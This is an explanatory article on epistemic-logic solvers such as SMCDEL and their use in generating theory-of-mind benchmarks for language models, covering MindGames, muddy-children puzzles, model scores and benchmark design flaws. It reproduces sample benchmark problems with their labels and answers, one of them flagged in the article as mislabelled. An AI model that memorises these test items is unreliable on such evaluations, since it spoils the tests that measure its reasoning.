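A translation is valid only for the law it started from. Van Benthem and colleagues work through the muddy children puzzle with three children who all see each other. After "at least one of you is muddy", the announcement "nobody knows" translates to "at least two are muddy". When the children repeat the announcement, the program has to translate it again with the new law, which now gives "all three are muddy". If the program reused the first translation, the second announcement would leave the law unchanged.

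To compute common knowledge, the program starts with $\top$ and repeatedly replaces its current formula $\alpha$ with "$\varphi$ is true and everyone knows $\alpha$" until the formula stops changing. Suppose $\varphi$ is "somebody is muddy" and the two children have not yet heard from their father. The first pass gives $p_1 \lor p_2$. The second gives $p_1 \land p_2$, since each child has to see mud on the other to know that somebody is muddy. The third gives $\bot$, so the fact is not common knowledge in any world, even the one where both are muddy. After the father's announcement, the law is $p_1 \lor p_2$, and the first pass gives that same formula, which then stops changing. It is true in every remaining world, so the fact is common knowledge in all of them.

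### Binary decision diagrams

The law gets longer with every announcement, even when its content gets simpler. After two rounds of silence from the three children, the law is a long string of clauses equivalent to $p_1 \land p_2 \land p_3$. SMCDEL avoids this by storing the law as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes/no questions about the basic statements, always in the same order, with "true" or "false" at the end of every path.

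You build one by starting with the full tree of questions and applying two rules, which Miedema and Gattinger (2023) explain in *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles*. The first rule merges identical parts of the tree. The second drops a question if both answers lead to the same place.

Suppose the law is "at least two of the three children are muddy". The full tree has seven questions, with one about child 1, two about child 2 and four about child 3. If children 1 and 2 are both muddy, the law is already satisfied, and if both are clean, it is already broken, so two of the questions about child 3 are unnecessary. The other two come up when exactly one of children 1 and 2 is muddy. In both cases the outcome depends only on whether child 3 is muddy, so the two questions merge into one, leaving four questions in total.

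For "at least $k$ of $n$ children are muddy", the diagram only has to record how many muddy and how many clean children have been counted so far. The outcome is still open while the muddy count is below $k$ and the clean count is at most $n - k$. This gives $k$ possible muddy counts and $n - k + 1$ possible clean counts, so there are $k(n - k + 1)$ questions. Suppose forty children are all muddy and hear that at least one of them is. At the start of round 20, the remaining worlds are those with at least twenty muddy children. There are about 619 billion of them, but the diagram has only $20 \times 21 = 420$ questions.

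Once the order of the questions is fixed, equivalent formulas always have the same diagram. To check whether a statement is true in every possible world, the program builds the diagram for "if the law holds, then the statement is true" and tests whether it is just "true". The quantifier $\forall p$ is also a standard operation on diagrams, and it removes the questions about $p$.

For some laws, the order of the diagram's questions can affect its size more than the number of agents does. Suppose there are twenty couples and the law is "in at least one couple, both partners are muddy". If the questions about one partner from every couple come before any about the other partners, the diagram needs separate paths for all $2^{20}$ combinations of answers. Behnke and colleagues use a formula of this shape, and in this order its diagram has $2^{n+1}$ nodes for $n$ couples, or about two million for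 twenty. If the questions about both partners in a couple come before those about the next couple, the diagram needs only forty question nodes.

Miedema and Gattinger also tried other versions of the second rule, such as one that drops a question if the answer must be "no" for the formula to be true. The gains depend on the puzzle. In the Sum and Product puzzle, one person learns the sum of two hidden numbers, another learns their product, and they work out the numbers from each other's remarks. When the sum is at most 50, the best version cuts the average diagram from 1,569 to 754 nodes. For the muddy children, the new versions do no better than ordinary diagrams with a standard optimisation.

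### Events that some agents miss

Public announcements can delete possible worlds, but they cannot change physical facts or keep information from some of the agents. The Sally-Anne story, which psychologists use to test whether children can attribute false beliefs to other people, involves both. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child has to say where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is "in the basket", but children under four generally say "in the box".

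To compute that answer, logicians describe the move with an event model. This looks much like a Kripke model, but it contains events instead of worlds. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to happen, and a postcondition, which lists the facts it changes. Each agent also has a relation that records what the agent takes to be happening. Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing*, uses two events for Anne's move:

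| If this event happens | Precondition | Facts it changes | Anne thinks it is | Sally thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move (actual) | none | marble leaves the basket and enters the box | Move | Nothing |
| Nothing | none | none | Nothing | Nothing |

The product update combines an event model with a Kripke model to give the next Kripke model. It has three steps.

1. Pair each world $w$ with each event $e$ whose precondition is true in $w$. Each pair $(w, e)$ is a world in the new Kripke model.
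2. Give $(w, e)$ the same facts as $w$, except where the postcondition of $e$ changes them.
3. Let an agent consider $(v, f)$ possible from $(w, e)$ if the agent considered $v$ possible from $w$ and considers $f$ possible from $e$.

Just before the move, there is one world. The marble is in the basket, and both Sally and Anne consider only this world possible. Neither event has a precondition, so step 1 produces two worlds, one for each event. In step 2, the marble ends up in the box in the first and stays in the basket in the second. Step 3 gives the relations:

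| In this world | The marble is in the | Anne considers possible | Sally considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved (actual) | box | Moved | Not moved |
| Not moved | basket | Not moved | Not moved |

In the actual world, Sally considers only one world possible, the one where the marble has not moved. She therefore believes that the marble is in the basket, by the usual truth clause with "believes" in place of "knows". When she returns, another update records that she is in the room but does not change her belief.

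The table also gives the answers to second-order questions. Anne considers only the actual world possible, and in that world Sally believes the marble is in the basket, so Anne believes that Sally believes this. Sally also wrongly believes that Anne believes the marble is in the basket. DEL-ToM, a method for checking language models' reasoning about beliefs step by step, uses the same update.

### Why a solver for knowledge cannot represent Sally

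Sally does not consider the actual world possible, which S5 forbids. Her relation is also not symmetric, because she considers "Not moved" possible from "Moved" but not the other way round. It is therefore not an equivalence relation. However, it meets the conditions of KD45, because she always considers at least one world possible and is right about what her own beliefs are.

Adding the missing links to Sally's relation would make the story fit an S5 solver, but she would then consider both worlds possible and so would not know where the marble is. This would change her state of mind from a false belief to a suspicion that Anne may have moved the marble. The label would be "I don't know", when the correct answer on the test is "in the basket".

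The same problem arises with nested questions. Bolander cites a principle from Hintikka that if I know that you know something, then I know it myself, because knowledge is always true. A solver that represents only knowledge therefore cannot model one agent correctly attributing a false belief to another, which is the ability the Sally-Anne test measures.

Like the observation matrix, SMCDEL's lists of observed statements can produce only equivalence relations. To model belief, van Benthem and colleagues replace each list with a formula about two worlds. Plain letters describe the world the agent is in, and letters with a prime describe a world the agent considers possible.

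In *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL*, Gattinger (2019) uses this device for the Sally-Anne story. Let $t$ mean that the marble is in the basket and $q$ that Anne has moved it. Leaving aside whether Sally is in the room, the law after the move is $t \leftrightarrow \neg q$, so the marble is in the basket just when Anne has not moved it. Anne's formula is $q \leftrightarrow q'$: she considers a world possible if it agrees with her own about the move. Sally's formula is $\neg q'$, so wherever she is, she considers possible only worlds with no move. "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket" then translates to

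$$\forall t' \forall q'\,\big((t' \leftrightarrow \neg q') \to (\neg q' \to t')\big),$$

which is always true. The program reaches the right answer without listing the two worlds.

Changing facts is more awkward in this encoding than in a Kripke model, because a world consists only of its truth values. If the program overwrote $t$, it would lose the old value, which the agents' formulas may still refer to. Gattinger therefore copies the old value into a new statement before changing $t$, and removes the copy later if the law already fixes its value.

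A solver needs a logic of belief when an agent misunderstands what kind of event has taken place, not whenever the event's content is private. Van Benthem and colleagues describe Alice opening a letter about a job while Bob watches. Bob doesn't learn whether she got the job, but he does learn that she now knows. There are two possible events, good news and bad news, which Alice can tell apart and Bob cannot. Both agents' relations are equivalences, so S5 is enough. If Alice instead reads the letter in secret, Bob wrongly continues to believe that she doesn't know, and the solver needs a more general relation.

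### Two ways to get the wrong label

A belief solver can also fail when an agent with a false belief hears the truth. Suppose that Sally comes back and Anne says, "The marble is in the box." If the solver treats this as an ordinary public announcement, it deletes the world where the marble is in the basket, which was the only world Sally considered possible. With no worlds left to check, every statement counts as believed, so the solver would answer "yes" whether asked if Sally believes the marble is in the basket or if she believes it is in the box. Bolander avoids the problem because nobody makes an announcement in his stories and none of his events has a precondition. A test that mixes false beliefs with announcements needs some rule for how agents revise their beliefs, or at least a check that every agent still considers some world possible.

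The other error comes from the event model for Anne's move, which contains the assumption that Sally doesn't see it. Bolander considers a shorter story in which Sally puts the marble in the basket, stays in the room, and watches Anne move it. If we apply the same event model, Sally still believes that the marble is in the basket. The product update is computed correctly, but the event model is wrong for this story. Anyone who generates test stories by adding, removing or reordering steps could produce many wrong labels this way.

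Bolander fixes this by attaching conditions to the relations in the event model. When Anne moves the marble, Sally recognizes the move if she can see Anne, and otherwise thinks nothing is happening. New basic statements of the form "agent $i$ sees agent $j$" record who is watching whom, and events such as leaving the room change which of these are true. The same description of "Anne moves the marble" then works in both stories. It is also much shorter, because it needs only two events for any number of agents. An ordinary event model that covers every combination of watchers needs $2^{n-1} + 1$ events for $n$ agents, or 513 for ten.

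### How hard the problem is, and how fast the programs are

Events that only some agents notice can make a Kripke model grow, while public announcements can only shrink it. Anne's move turned one world into two. Ten such events could turn one world into 1,024, unless the solver finds worlds it can safely merge.

Complexity theory measures how the work grows with the size of the input. A polynomial-time method takes a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. A problem is PSPACE-complete if a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory and it is at least as hard as every other problem of that kind. Researchers generally expect that such problems have no polynomial-time solution. Behnke and colleagues completed the following picture in November 2025:

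| How the input describes the situation | Knowledge, with no events | With public announcements | With general events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke model, world by world | polynomial time | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact encoding, as in SMCDEL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The upper left entries reflect a simple procedure, in which a solver takes the parts of a formula one at a time, from the inside out, and marks the worlds where each is true. For general events, a belief solver has to decide whether a statement about beliefs is true after a given sequence of events in a given initial situation. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) proved that this task is PSPACE-complete even if every relation is an equivalence and there is only one actual world, so the difficulty doesn't come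 from false beliefs. In their proof, a short sequence of events builds a separate group of worlds for every possible combination of truth values.

The two rows measure the work against different inputs, so the fact that questions that took polynomial time in the top row are PSPACE-complete in the bottom row is not a strong argument against compact encodings. For forty muddy children, the input in the top row is a list of $2^{40}$ worlds, about 1.1 trillion, and even a method that is polynomial in the length of that list is impractical. The input in the bottom row is forty statements, a law and forty lists of observed statements. The same running time can be polynomial in the length of the list of worlds but exponential in the length of this shorter description.

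Some inputs really are hard. Suppose each agent $i$ observes every statement except $p_i$, as in the muddy children puzzle, and the law allows every combination of truth values. Then "agent 1 knows that $\varphi$" means $\forall p_1\,\varphi$, and "agent 2 considers $\varphi$ possible" means $\exists p_2\,\varphi$, which is true if at least one value of $p_2$ makes $\varphi$ true. "Agent 1 knows that agent 2 considers $\varphi$ possible" is therefore $\forall p_1 \exists p_2\,\varphi$. With more agents, we can write formulas with any string of alternating quantifiers, and evaluating such formulas is the standard example of a PSPACE-complete problem. Behnke and colleagues use this correspondence in their proof.

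A result of this kind concerns the worst case, and the usual puzzles are far from it because their questions nest knowledge only a few levels deep and their laws have small diagrams. SMCDEL also gives up the guarantee of modest memory use to gain speed. Behnke and colleagues point out that its method can need exponential memory, for instance when an announcement has a huge diagram like the one for the twenty couples. It finishes quickly if the diagrams stay small.

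Van Benthem and colleagues timed SMCDEL on the muddy children puzzle. The program had to find and verify how many times $n$ muddy children must announce "nobody knows" before they all know they are muddy, which is $n - 1$. SMCDEL took less than a second for up to forty children on an ordinary desktop computer, with a 3.30 GHz Intel Core i3-2120 processor and 4 GB of memory. DEMO-S5, an optimised model checker that lists every world, soon became too slow to use as the number of children grew. The timings are in the May 2016 manuscript, and the journal version appeared in March 2018.

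They also tested a version of SMCDEL that first builds the full Kripke model and then translates it into the compact encoding. This version was slower than DEMO-S5 on small puzzles and only slightly faster on puzzles with nine or more children. Most of the time therefore goes into generating the list of worlds rather than evaluating formulas on it. Behnke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory and recommend writing a situation directly in the compact form.

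SMCDEL's results on other puzzles vary. In the dining cryptographers problem, a group of diners use secret coin flips and public statements to find out whether one of them paid the bill, without revealing who. With 160 diners and 12,881 basic statements, SMCDEL took 8.1 seconds to check a claim about what one diner learns. It was slower than DEMO-S5 on Sum and Product, taking just under two seconds compared with less than one. The law for that puzzle has to encode that one number is the product of two others, and multiplication produces large diagrams.

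The muddy children timings come from a favourable case, in which everyone sees everyone else and every child is muddy. After each round, the law depends only on how many children are muddy, so its diagram stays small. When Gabay and colleagues fill the observation matrix at random, the answers in each round also depend on which children are muddy, and the diagrams may be larger. With ten agents, the size of the diagrams hardly matters, because the elimination algorithm can list the worlds.

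## How is a solver turned into a test for language models?

A test needs every problem in two forms, a formal description for the solver and English text for the language model. For *MindGames*, Damien Sileo and Antoine Lernould of the University of Lille wrote a program that draws a situation at random and writes it both as a short English story and as code for the solver SMCDEL.

### One problem from start to finish

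Each problem consists of a premise, a hypothesis and a label that records whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. The program first chooses two to four agents and gives them random names. Each agent has one basic statement, such as "Karl's forehead is muddy", and an observation matrix records which of these statements each agent can check.

The program then generates the announcements. The first is always that someone is muddy (or thirsty, or holds a red card, depending on the setting). The program may add more, up to the number of agents, each about a fact or about what somebody knows. It negates 80% of the announcements about knowledge, because agents can often learn something from hearing that another agent does *not* know something. Finally, it draws a hypothesis about what one agent knows, either about the facts or about another agent's knowledge.

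One of the published problems, which Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, displays together with its code, is about Karl and Hyacinth. They can see each other. After the announcement that someone's forehead is muddy, they hear that Karl "does not know whether or not everyone's forehead is muddy". The hypothesis is "Karl can now know that Hyacinth's forehead is muddy." In code, the problem looks like this:

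- `VARS 1,2` lists the basic statements. Statement 1 is "Karl is muddy" and statement 2 is "Hyacinth is muddy".
- `LAW Top` allows every combination of truth values.
- `OBS Agenta:2 Agentb:1` is the observation matrix. Karl, agent a, sees Hyacinth's forehead, and she sees his.
- `VALID?` asks whether everything after it is true in all the worlds.
- `[ ! (1|2) ]` is the first announcement.
- `[ ! ~(Agenta knows whether (1&2)) ]` is the second, with `~` for "not".
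- `(Agenta knows that 2)` is the hypothesis.

The first announcement removes the world where both are clean. The second removes the world where only Karl is muddy, because there he would see that Hyacinth is clean and know that not everyone is muddy. Hyacinth is muddy in both remaining worlds and Karl can see her, so the hypothesis is true in both and the label is "entailment".

The story doesn't specify who is muddy, so SMCDEL checks the hypothesis in every world that the premise leaves open, whereas the solver of Gabay and colleagues is given the actual world. Karl can see that Hyacinth is muddy, but the reader has to infer it from Karl's ignorance.

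The hypotheses use "can know" because, as Sileo and Lernould point out, an agent may have enough information to infer something and still fail to do so. However, the code uses the same operator for "does not know" in an announcement and "can know" in a hypothesis, a choice that is open to dispute.

Random announcements sometimes make a problem impossible. "Karl does not know whether Hyacinth's forehead is muddy" is false in every world, since he can see her. Announcing it would leave no worlds, and SMCDEL would then report any hypothesis as valid. To catch these cases, the program adds a statement, number 0, that appears nowhere else in the problem, and uses SMCDEL to check whether 0 is valid after the announcements. If any world remains, so does a copy of it in which 0 is false, so 0 is not valid. If SMCDEL reports that 0 is valid, no worlds remain and the program discards the problem.

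For their experiments, Sileo and Lernould limited the problems to at most three agents, removed duplicates, and dropped surplus problems until exactly half the labels were true. This left 400 problems in each of four settings. Sileo and Lernould's *Mindgame dataset* (2023) describes the larger public release, which includes problems with four agents. The release has 11,174 problems for training, 3,725 for validation and 3,725 for testing.

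### Who sees what in the four settings

| Setting | Example of a basic statement | What each agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead | Karl's forehead is muddy | every forehead except their own |
| Forehead with mirror | Karl's forehead is muddy | every forehead, including their own |
| Thirst | Karl is thirsty | only whether they themselves are thirsty |
| Cards | Karl picked a red card | a random selection of cards, which the story lists |

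The thirst setting reverses the forehead setting, so each agent knows its own state but not the others'. It comes from a joke in which a bartender asks some logicians whether they all want a drink. Each says "I don't know" until the last one says "Yes". A logician who wasn't thirsty would have known that the answer was no, so the others can infer from each "I don't know" that the speaker is thirsty.

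The mirror removes most of the difficulty because every agent can now tell every world from every other. Everybody therefore knows *whether* any given statement is true, including statements about what other people know. A hypothesis of the form "Ann can know whether ..." is always true, but "Ann can know that ..." is true only if the premise already implies the statement.

In the card setting, each agent sees one card on average, and the story has to list who sees which. The published dataset has a fault here. In one problem shown on Hugging Face, Mark sees Dixie's card and Randall's card, Randall sees his own, and Dixie sees none. The hypothesis is that Dixie can know whether Mark can know that Randall picked a red card. Mark knows this exactly when Randall's card is red, and Dixie can't tell whether it is. The hypothesis therefore does not follow, but the dataset labels it "entailment".

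The error is in the code's `OBS` line, which gives agent a cards 1 and 3 and agent b card 3. In the story, Mark sees cards 1 and 3 and Randall sees card 3, but agents a and b are Dixie and Mark. The program seems to have skipped Dixie, who sees no card, and moved the others up one place. At least four other published card problems have the same shift, although their labels are still correct. The shift occurs whenever an agent who sees no card comes before one who does. With three agents who each see each card with probability one third, that would be about 42% of problems. Far fewer will have a wrong label, but a language model that reads the story correctly loses marks on those that do.

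### The problem that GPT-4 missed

Sileo and Lernould include one problem that GPT-4 got wrong in May 2023. Robert and one other person are in a room with a mirror. They hear that someone's forehead is muddy, then hear twice that not everyone's is. The problem asks whether Robert can now know if everyone's forehead is muddy, and GPT-4 answered "False".

The first announcement removes the one of the four possible worlds where both are clean, the second removes the one where both are muddy, and the repetition removes none. "Everyone is muddy" is false in both remaining worlds, so Robert knows that it is false and therefore knows whether it is true. This takes hardly any reasoning, because he learned it directly from the second announcement.

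GPT-4's explanation began with the correct inference that at least one person is clean. It then switched to another question and concluded that Robert could not tell whether his own forehead was muddy. This is also wrong, because Robert can look in the mirror. Even without a mirror, he could work out the answer by looking at the other person, since exactly one of them is muddy.

### What a small classifier can pick up

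Robert's problem has a shortcut, because the story mentions a mirror and the hypothesis says "can now know whether", which makes the answer "True" whatever the announcements were. Other shortcuts exist because every premise announces that someone is muddy. It is therefore always false that an agent can know that *nobody* is muddy, and always true that an agent can know whether *someone* is. A program could learn such regularities from labelled examples and score well without keeping track of any possible worlds.

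Sileo and Lernould checked for this by training deberta-small, a small language model with six layers and 44 million parameters, excluding those for its vocabulary. The model was not designed for epistemic logic and cannot write out intermediate steps. After training on about 11,200 problems, it classified 83% of the validation problems correctly. Sileo and Lernould also tried simpler methods based on which words occur in a problem, but these handled negation poorly.

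The released dataset records the classifier's answer and confidence for each problem and combines them into a difficulty score from 0 (confidently right) to 2 (confidently wrong). The "nobody" and "someone" problems mostly score near 0. Karl and Hyacinth's problem scores 0.26 because the classifier was right but only 74% confident.

The classifier was over 99% confident, correctly, that Michelle can know whether Tyree can know *whether* Tyree is thirsty. In the thirst setting, people always know whether they themselves are thirsty. But it was also 95% confident that Carl can know whether Marcus can know *that* Marcus is thirsty, which is wrong. Marcus knows *that* he is thirsty only if he is, and Carl has no way to tell. The classifier seems to have learned a pattern for questions about people's own thirst and applied it without distinguishing *that* from *whether*.

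Sileo and Lernould assumed that a problem contains a shortcut if the classifier gets it right with high confidence. That may be too harsh, because a trained network could have learned some of the logic of problems this small. But we can't tell from the score whether it learned logic or a shortcut. If a language model trained on *MindGames* problems reaches 80% on new ones, that is no evidence of reasoning about knowledge, since deberta-small did better.

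In the end they selected problems at random instead of filtering out the easy ones, because the language models they tested were already failing on those.

### The scores in 2023 and 2024

Two researchers in natural language processing, whose only instruction was to judge whether the hypothesis followed, answered 50 problems from each setting. They averaged 94%, with an agreement of 0.89. Most of their errors came from confusing "know whether" with "know that".

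Sileo and Lernould tested whether larger language models do better on *MindGames*. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had recently reported that they do better on standard psychological tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people, but those tests are widely discussed in print and may have been in the training data. On *MindGames*, the Pythia family of open models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed no improvement with size when the prompt contained only the problem. The larger Pythia models did better when the prompt also included five solved examples. Four GPT-3 models, which Sileo and Lernould took to range from 350 million to 174 billion parameters, showed no clear trend. A model that guesses on 400 balanced problems will score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so small differences between models could easily be due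 to chance.

They also tried 20 problems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two newest models at the time. GPT-3.5 solved 12 and GPT-4 solved 14. Coin tosses would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time, so this was only an informal check. All these models are now several generations old, and their scores are only of historical interest.

A year later, in *ToM-LM*, Tang and Belle (2024) tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 200 of the test problems, half with the answer "TRUE", and it got 58% right. After training on 150 problems with their answers, it reached 76%. It reached 91% when they trained it to write SMCDEL code and let the solver find the answer. Given what deberta-small achieved, the 18-point gain from 150 answers is hard to interpret, because the model might have learned to reason about knowledge or just to answer "FALSE" when a problem contains "nobody".

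Tang and Belle also found that the model answered "TRUE" too often unless it had learned to write code. They interpret this as a weakness on false-belief tasks, like the Sally-Anne story. That interpretation doesn't apply to *MindGames* in general, because its labels come from S5, which rules out false beliefs. A *MindGames* problem is labeled "FALSE" when its hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

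### Choices that every such test has to make

A test with only two answers must also label hypotheses that the premise neither proves nor disproves. In one four-person problem with a mirror, the only announcement is that someone is muddy, and the hypothesis is that Terrie can know that Sherry is muddy. The hypothesis is true if Sherry is muddy, because Terrie can see her, and false if Sherry is clean. The problem is correctly labeled "not entailment", but the prompt is "True or False?" and the expected answer is "False", even though the hypothesis could be true.

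The wording of a question can make a correct answer look like a failure. Sileo and Lernould print a problem in which three people hear that someone is muddy and that Herbert knows whether someone is. The problem then asks whether Herbert can know that he is muddy. GPT-3.5 replied that the premise doesn't settle it, which they present as an example of its shallow reasoning. But GPT-3.5 was right, because Herbert knows that he is muddy if he sees two clean foreheads and not otherwise, and the story doesn't specify what he sees. Asking whether the hypothesis *follows* from the premise would have avoided the problem.

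A third answer helps only if the labels also have a third value. Tang and Belle let the model reply "I DON'T KNOW" if the context doesn't determine whether the hypothesis is true. By that definition, it is the right reply for Terrie and Herbert, but the labels are only true or false, so it could never be marked correct. This limitation made little difference in practice, because the untrained model gave a reply other than "TRUE" or "FALSE" to only one problem in 200. In the puzzles of Gabay and colleagues, "I don't know" is a reply about the agent's own knowledge, so the solver can label it.

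"I don't know" is never the right answer in the published test, because Gabay and colleagues ask only at the pivotal round, when the agent's answer changes to "Yes" or "No". The prompt includes the agent's own earlier replies, so a language model could copy the last "I don't know" in the rounds before the pivotal one and the "Yes" or "No" in the rounds after it. Asking only at the pivotal round means the test can't catch a language model that claims to know too early.

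Their labels are 55% "Yes" when everyone sees everyone else and 60% "Yes" with partial views, so a model that always says "Yes" would score 60% on the harder half. Olmo 3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered "No" to 99% of the standard muddy children puzzles, for a score of about 45%. A balanced test, or at least a report of how often each answer occurs, makes it easy to spot a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

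The grader also has to convert the model's reply into one of the permitted answers. For the Pythia and GPT-3 models, Sileo and Lernould compared the probabilities the model assigned to "True" and "False" as the next word. This avoids parsing errors, but the model can't reason in writing first. Gabay and colleagues read only the first non-empty line and ignore stray spaces, full stops and differences in apostrophes. This was enough for all the models they tested, but a model that reasons in writing before answering would fail because its answer isn't on the first line.

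A single correct choice between two or three options is weak evidence. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of multiple-choice tests in general in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. They also describe a remedy from an earlier test, ToMi, which has the option of counting a story as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly. A solver makes this easy, because it can supply the correct answers to as many questions about one premise as the tester wants. A model that guesses on five true-or-false questions will get all of them right only about 3% of the time.

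Adding agents, as Sileo and Lernould suggest, does not by itself make the problems much harder. One of their four-person problems includes the announcement that Frances is muddy three times, and the question is whether Laila can know whether Paola can know whether Frances is muddy. A random generator will produce many problems like this. *Reasoning Core* (2025), a set of problem generators for training language models, has a single difficulty setting for each task and controls the minimum depth of a problem as well as the maximum. For puzzles about knowledge, a tester could count the announcements that remove at least one world and discard problems with too few.

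Published problems also leak into training data. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the *MindGames* problems with each answer written out as a sentence, such as "The hypothesis does not logically follow the premise". A language model trained on this page may have memorized the answers. Gabay and colleagues wrote new stories for their puzzles to reduce this risk. A solver can label any problem, so a tester can also generate new ones for each test and keep them private.

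*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) generates problems in this way on a large scale, with an external solver for each task. The August 2026 version includes stories about nested beliefs in which agents miss events, observe them in private or deceive one another, going well beyond the public announcements of *MindGames*.

But a model can do well on new problems because it was trained on others from the same generator. Training on thousands of problems was enough for Deberta-small to score 83% on validation problems that were new to it but came from the same templates. The *Reasoning Core* problems are training material, so a language model may already have been trained on many stories of this kind. To find out whether it can do more than solve familiar problems, a tester has to change something that the generator held fixed, such as the kind of story or the pattern of who sees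 whom.

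## Do recent language models derive the answer or match a familiar puzzle?

A language model that solves the muddy children puzzle may have worked out who knows what, or may have recognised a famous puzzle and recalled the answer. Researchers used to describe this as a choice between reasoning and memorisation. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), for instance, aimed to measure memorisation with computer-generated puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. After training, language models solved nearly all of the training puzzles, which either reasoning or memorisation could explain.

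Gabay and colleagues think the choice between memorisation and reasoning is too coarse. A model could also match a new problem to a familiar one and reuse its solution with new names and numbers. They call this pattern-based reasoning and treat memorisation as the extreme case, in which the new problem is identical to the familiar one. By epistemic reasoning, they mean deriving the answer from what the agent sees, what was announced and what the others have answered. Their March 2026 benchmark tries to distinguish pattern-based from epistemic reasoning by separately varying the story and who sees whom.

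### Seven stories, with full and partial views

Three of the stories are classics: the muddy children, the wise men who cannot see their own hats, and the islanders who do not know their own eye colour. Gabay and colleagues wrote four new stories and found no published puzzle that uses them.

- **Safety Inspection:** tenants wear a green lanyard if their flat passed and a red one if it needs repairs.
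- **Health Screening:** a nurse gives each patient a sheet with other patients' test results.
- **Olympic Games:** a coach gives each gymnast a sheet showing which of the others reached the final.
- **Singing Contest:** a host puts a sticker on each singer's back to show who made a list of rising talents.

Each of the seven stories has 100 puzzles with full visibility, where everyone sees everyone except themselves, and 100 with partial visibility, where a random observation matrix determines who sees whom. That makes 1,400 puzzles in total. Every puzzle has ten agents, and the language model is agent 0. All the stories use the same parameter sets, so a difference in scores between two stories cannot come from their logic.

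In one gymnast puzzle with full visibility, the coach announces that at least one of the ten gymnasts reached the final. In round 1, the finalists say they know whether they reached it, and the others say they don't. The question in round 2 is whether agent 0, who sees one finalist, also reached the final. If agent 0 had, the other finalist would have seen a finalist in round 1 and could not have known her own result. The other finalist did know, so the answer is "No".

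The benchmark includes questions only about the pivotal round, which is round 2 for agent 0 here, so that a model cannot answer by copying one of the agent's earlier replies.

The partial-view puzzles are more uniform, since the announcement is always "at least eight" and the question always comes in round 3. Gabay and colleagues consider the first two rounds too shallow, because round 1 only requires reading the announcement and round 2 requires a single elimination. In round 3, an agent has to reason about what the others concluded from one another. Puzzles that first become solvable in that round cluster around a bound of eight.

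### The scores

Nine language models took the test, and four did well enough on the standard muddy children puzzle to go through to the main analysis. These are their macro F1 scores, rounded to two decimals:

| Language model | Full view, classic stories | Full view, new stories | Partial view, classic stories | Partial view, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
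| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

GPT-5 answered all 700 full-view puzzles correctly, and Gemini and Qwen made one or two mistakes each. Every model's score fell sharply on the partial-view puzzles.

Unlike accuracy, macro F1 is the average of two scores, the F1 for "Yes" and the F1 for "No". For "Yes", precision $P$ is the share of the model's "Yes" replies that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the puzzles labelled "Yes" that the model gets right. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if $P$ and $R$ are both high. "I don't know" is never the correct answer, so it has no F1 of its own, but every such reply lowers recall.

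This makes the low scores hard to read. With partial views, where 60% of the labels are "Yes", very different ways of answering lead to similar scores:

| Way of answering | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss between "Yes" and "No" | 50% | 0.49 |
| Always "Yes" | 60% | 0.38 |
| "I don't know" to four puzzles in five, right on the rest | 20% | 0.33 |
| Always "No" | 40% | 0.29 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0.00 |

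GPT-5 could have got its F1 score of 0.34 on the classic stories by guessing "Yes" almost every time, or by being too cautious and seldom committing to an answer, even if it was always right when it did. Gemini's 0.50 on the same stories is about what random guessing between "Yes" and "No" would score. GPT-5-nano almost certainly replied "I don't know" to most of the new stories, because to score 0.08 with only "Yes" and "No", it would have had to pick the wrong one about nine times out of ten. The share of each reply would be more informative than the F1 scores, but the paper doesn't give it for these four models.

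Gabay and colleagues also point out that results vary much more from puzzle to puzzle with partial views. This adds little to the accuracy figures, because the variance of right-or-wrong results is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy, and is therefore zero for a model that gets everything right.

All of these models now have successors. No one seems to have published a rerun on the language models of late 2026, so it would be rash to assume that they still fail.

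### Five models that had to answer first

The other five models scored close to 50% on the muddy children puzzle with full visibility, below the 55% they would have scored by always answering "Yes". GPT-4 and Mistral Small scored 52%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 48%, and Olmo 3-7B-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46%.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a surprise in this list, because it is the newest of the nine models and GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, got nearly everything right. The prompt is the likely cause. It asks for the answer first and the explanation on a new line, and only the first line counts. This order doesn't hurt the four models in the main analysis, which produce a long chain of reasoning before their visible reply, but a model that doesn't do this has to answer before it has worked anything out. Claude's optional thinking mode was probably off, since Gabay and colleagues ran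 the model at temperature 0 (the setting for the least random output), which Anthropic has not allowed with thinking.

The models that passed were exactly the ones that reason before replying. The five low scores show how the other models do without reasoning first, so they are not evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 cannot solve the muddy children puzzle.

Asking for the reasoning first and scoring the last line would be fairer. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tried something similar on HiToM, a test with nested beliefs up to the fourth order. When they prompted models to reason step by step before answering, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 52.5% to 64.7% for Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off.

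### A perfect score without any counting

The puzzles with full visibility can be solved without strong pattern-based reasoning, although Gabay and colleagues take the near-perfect scores on them as a sign of it.

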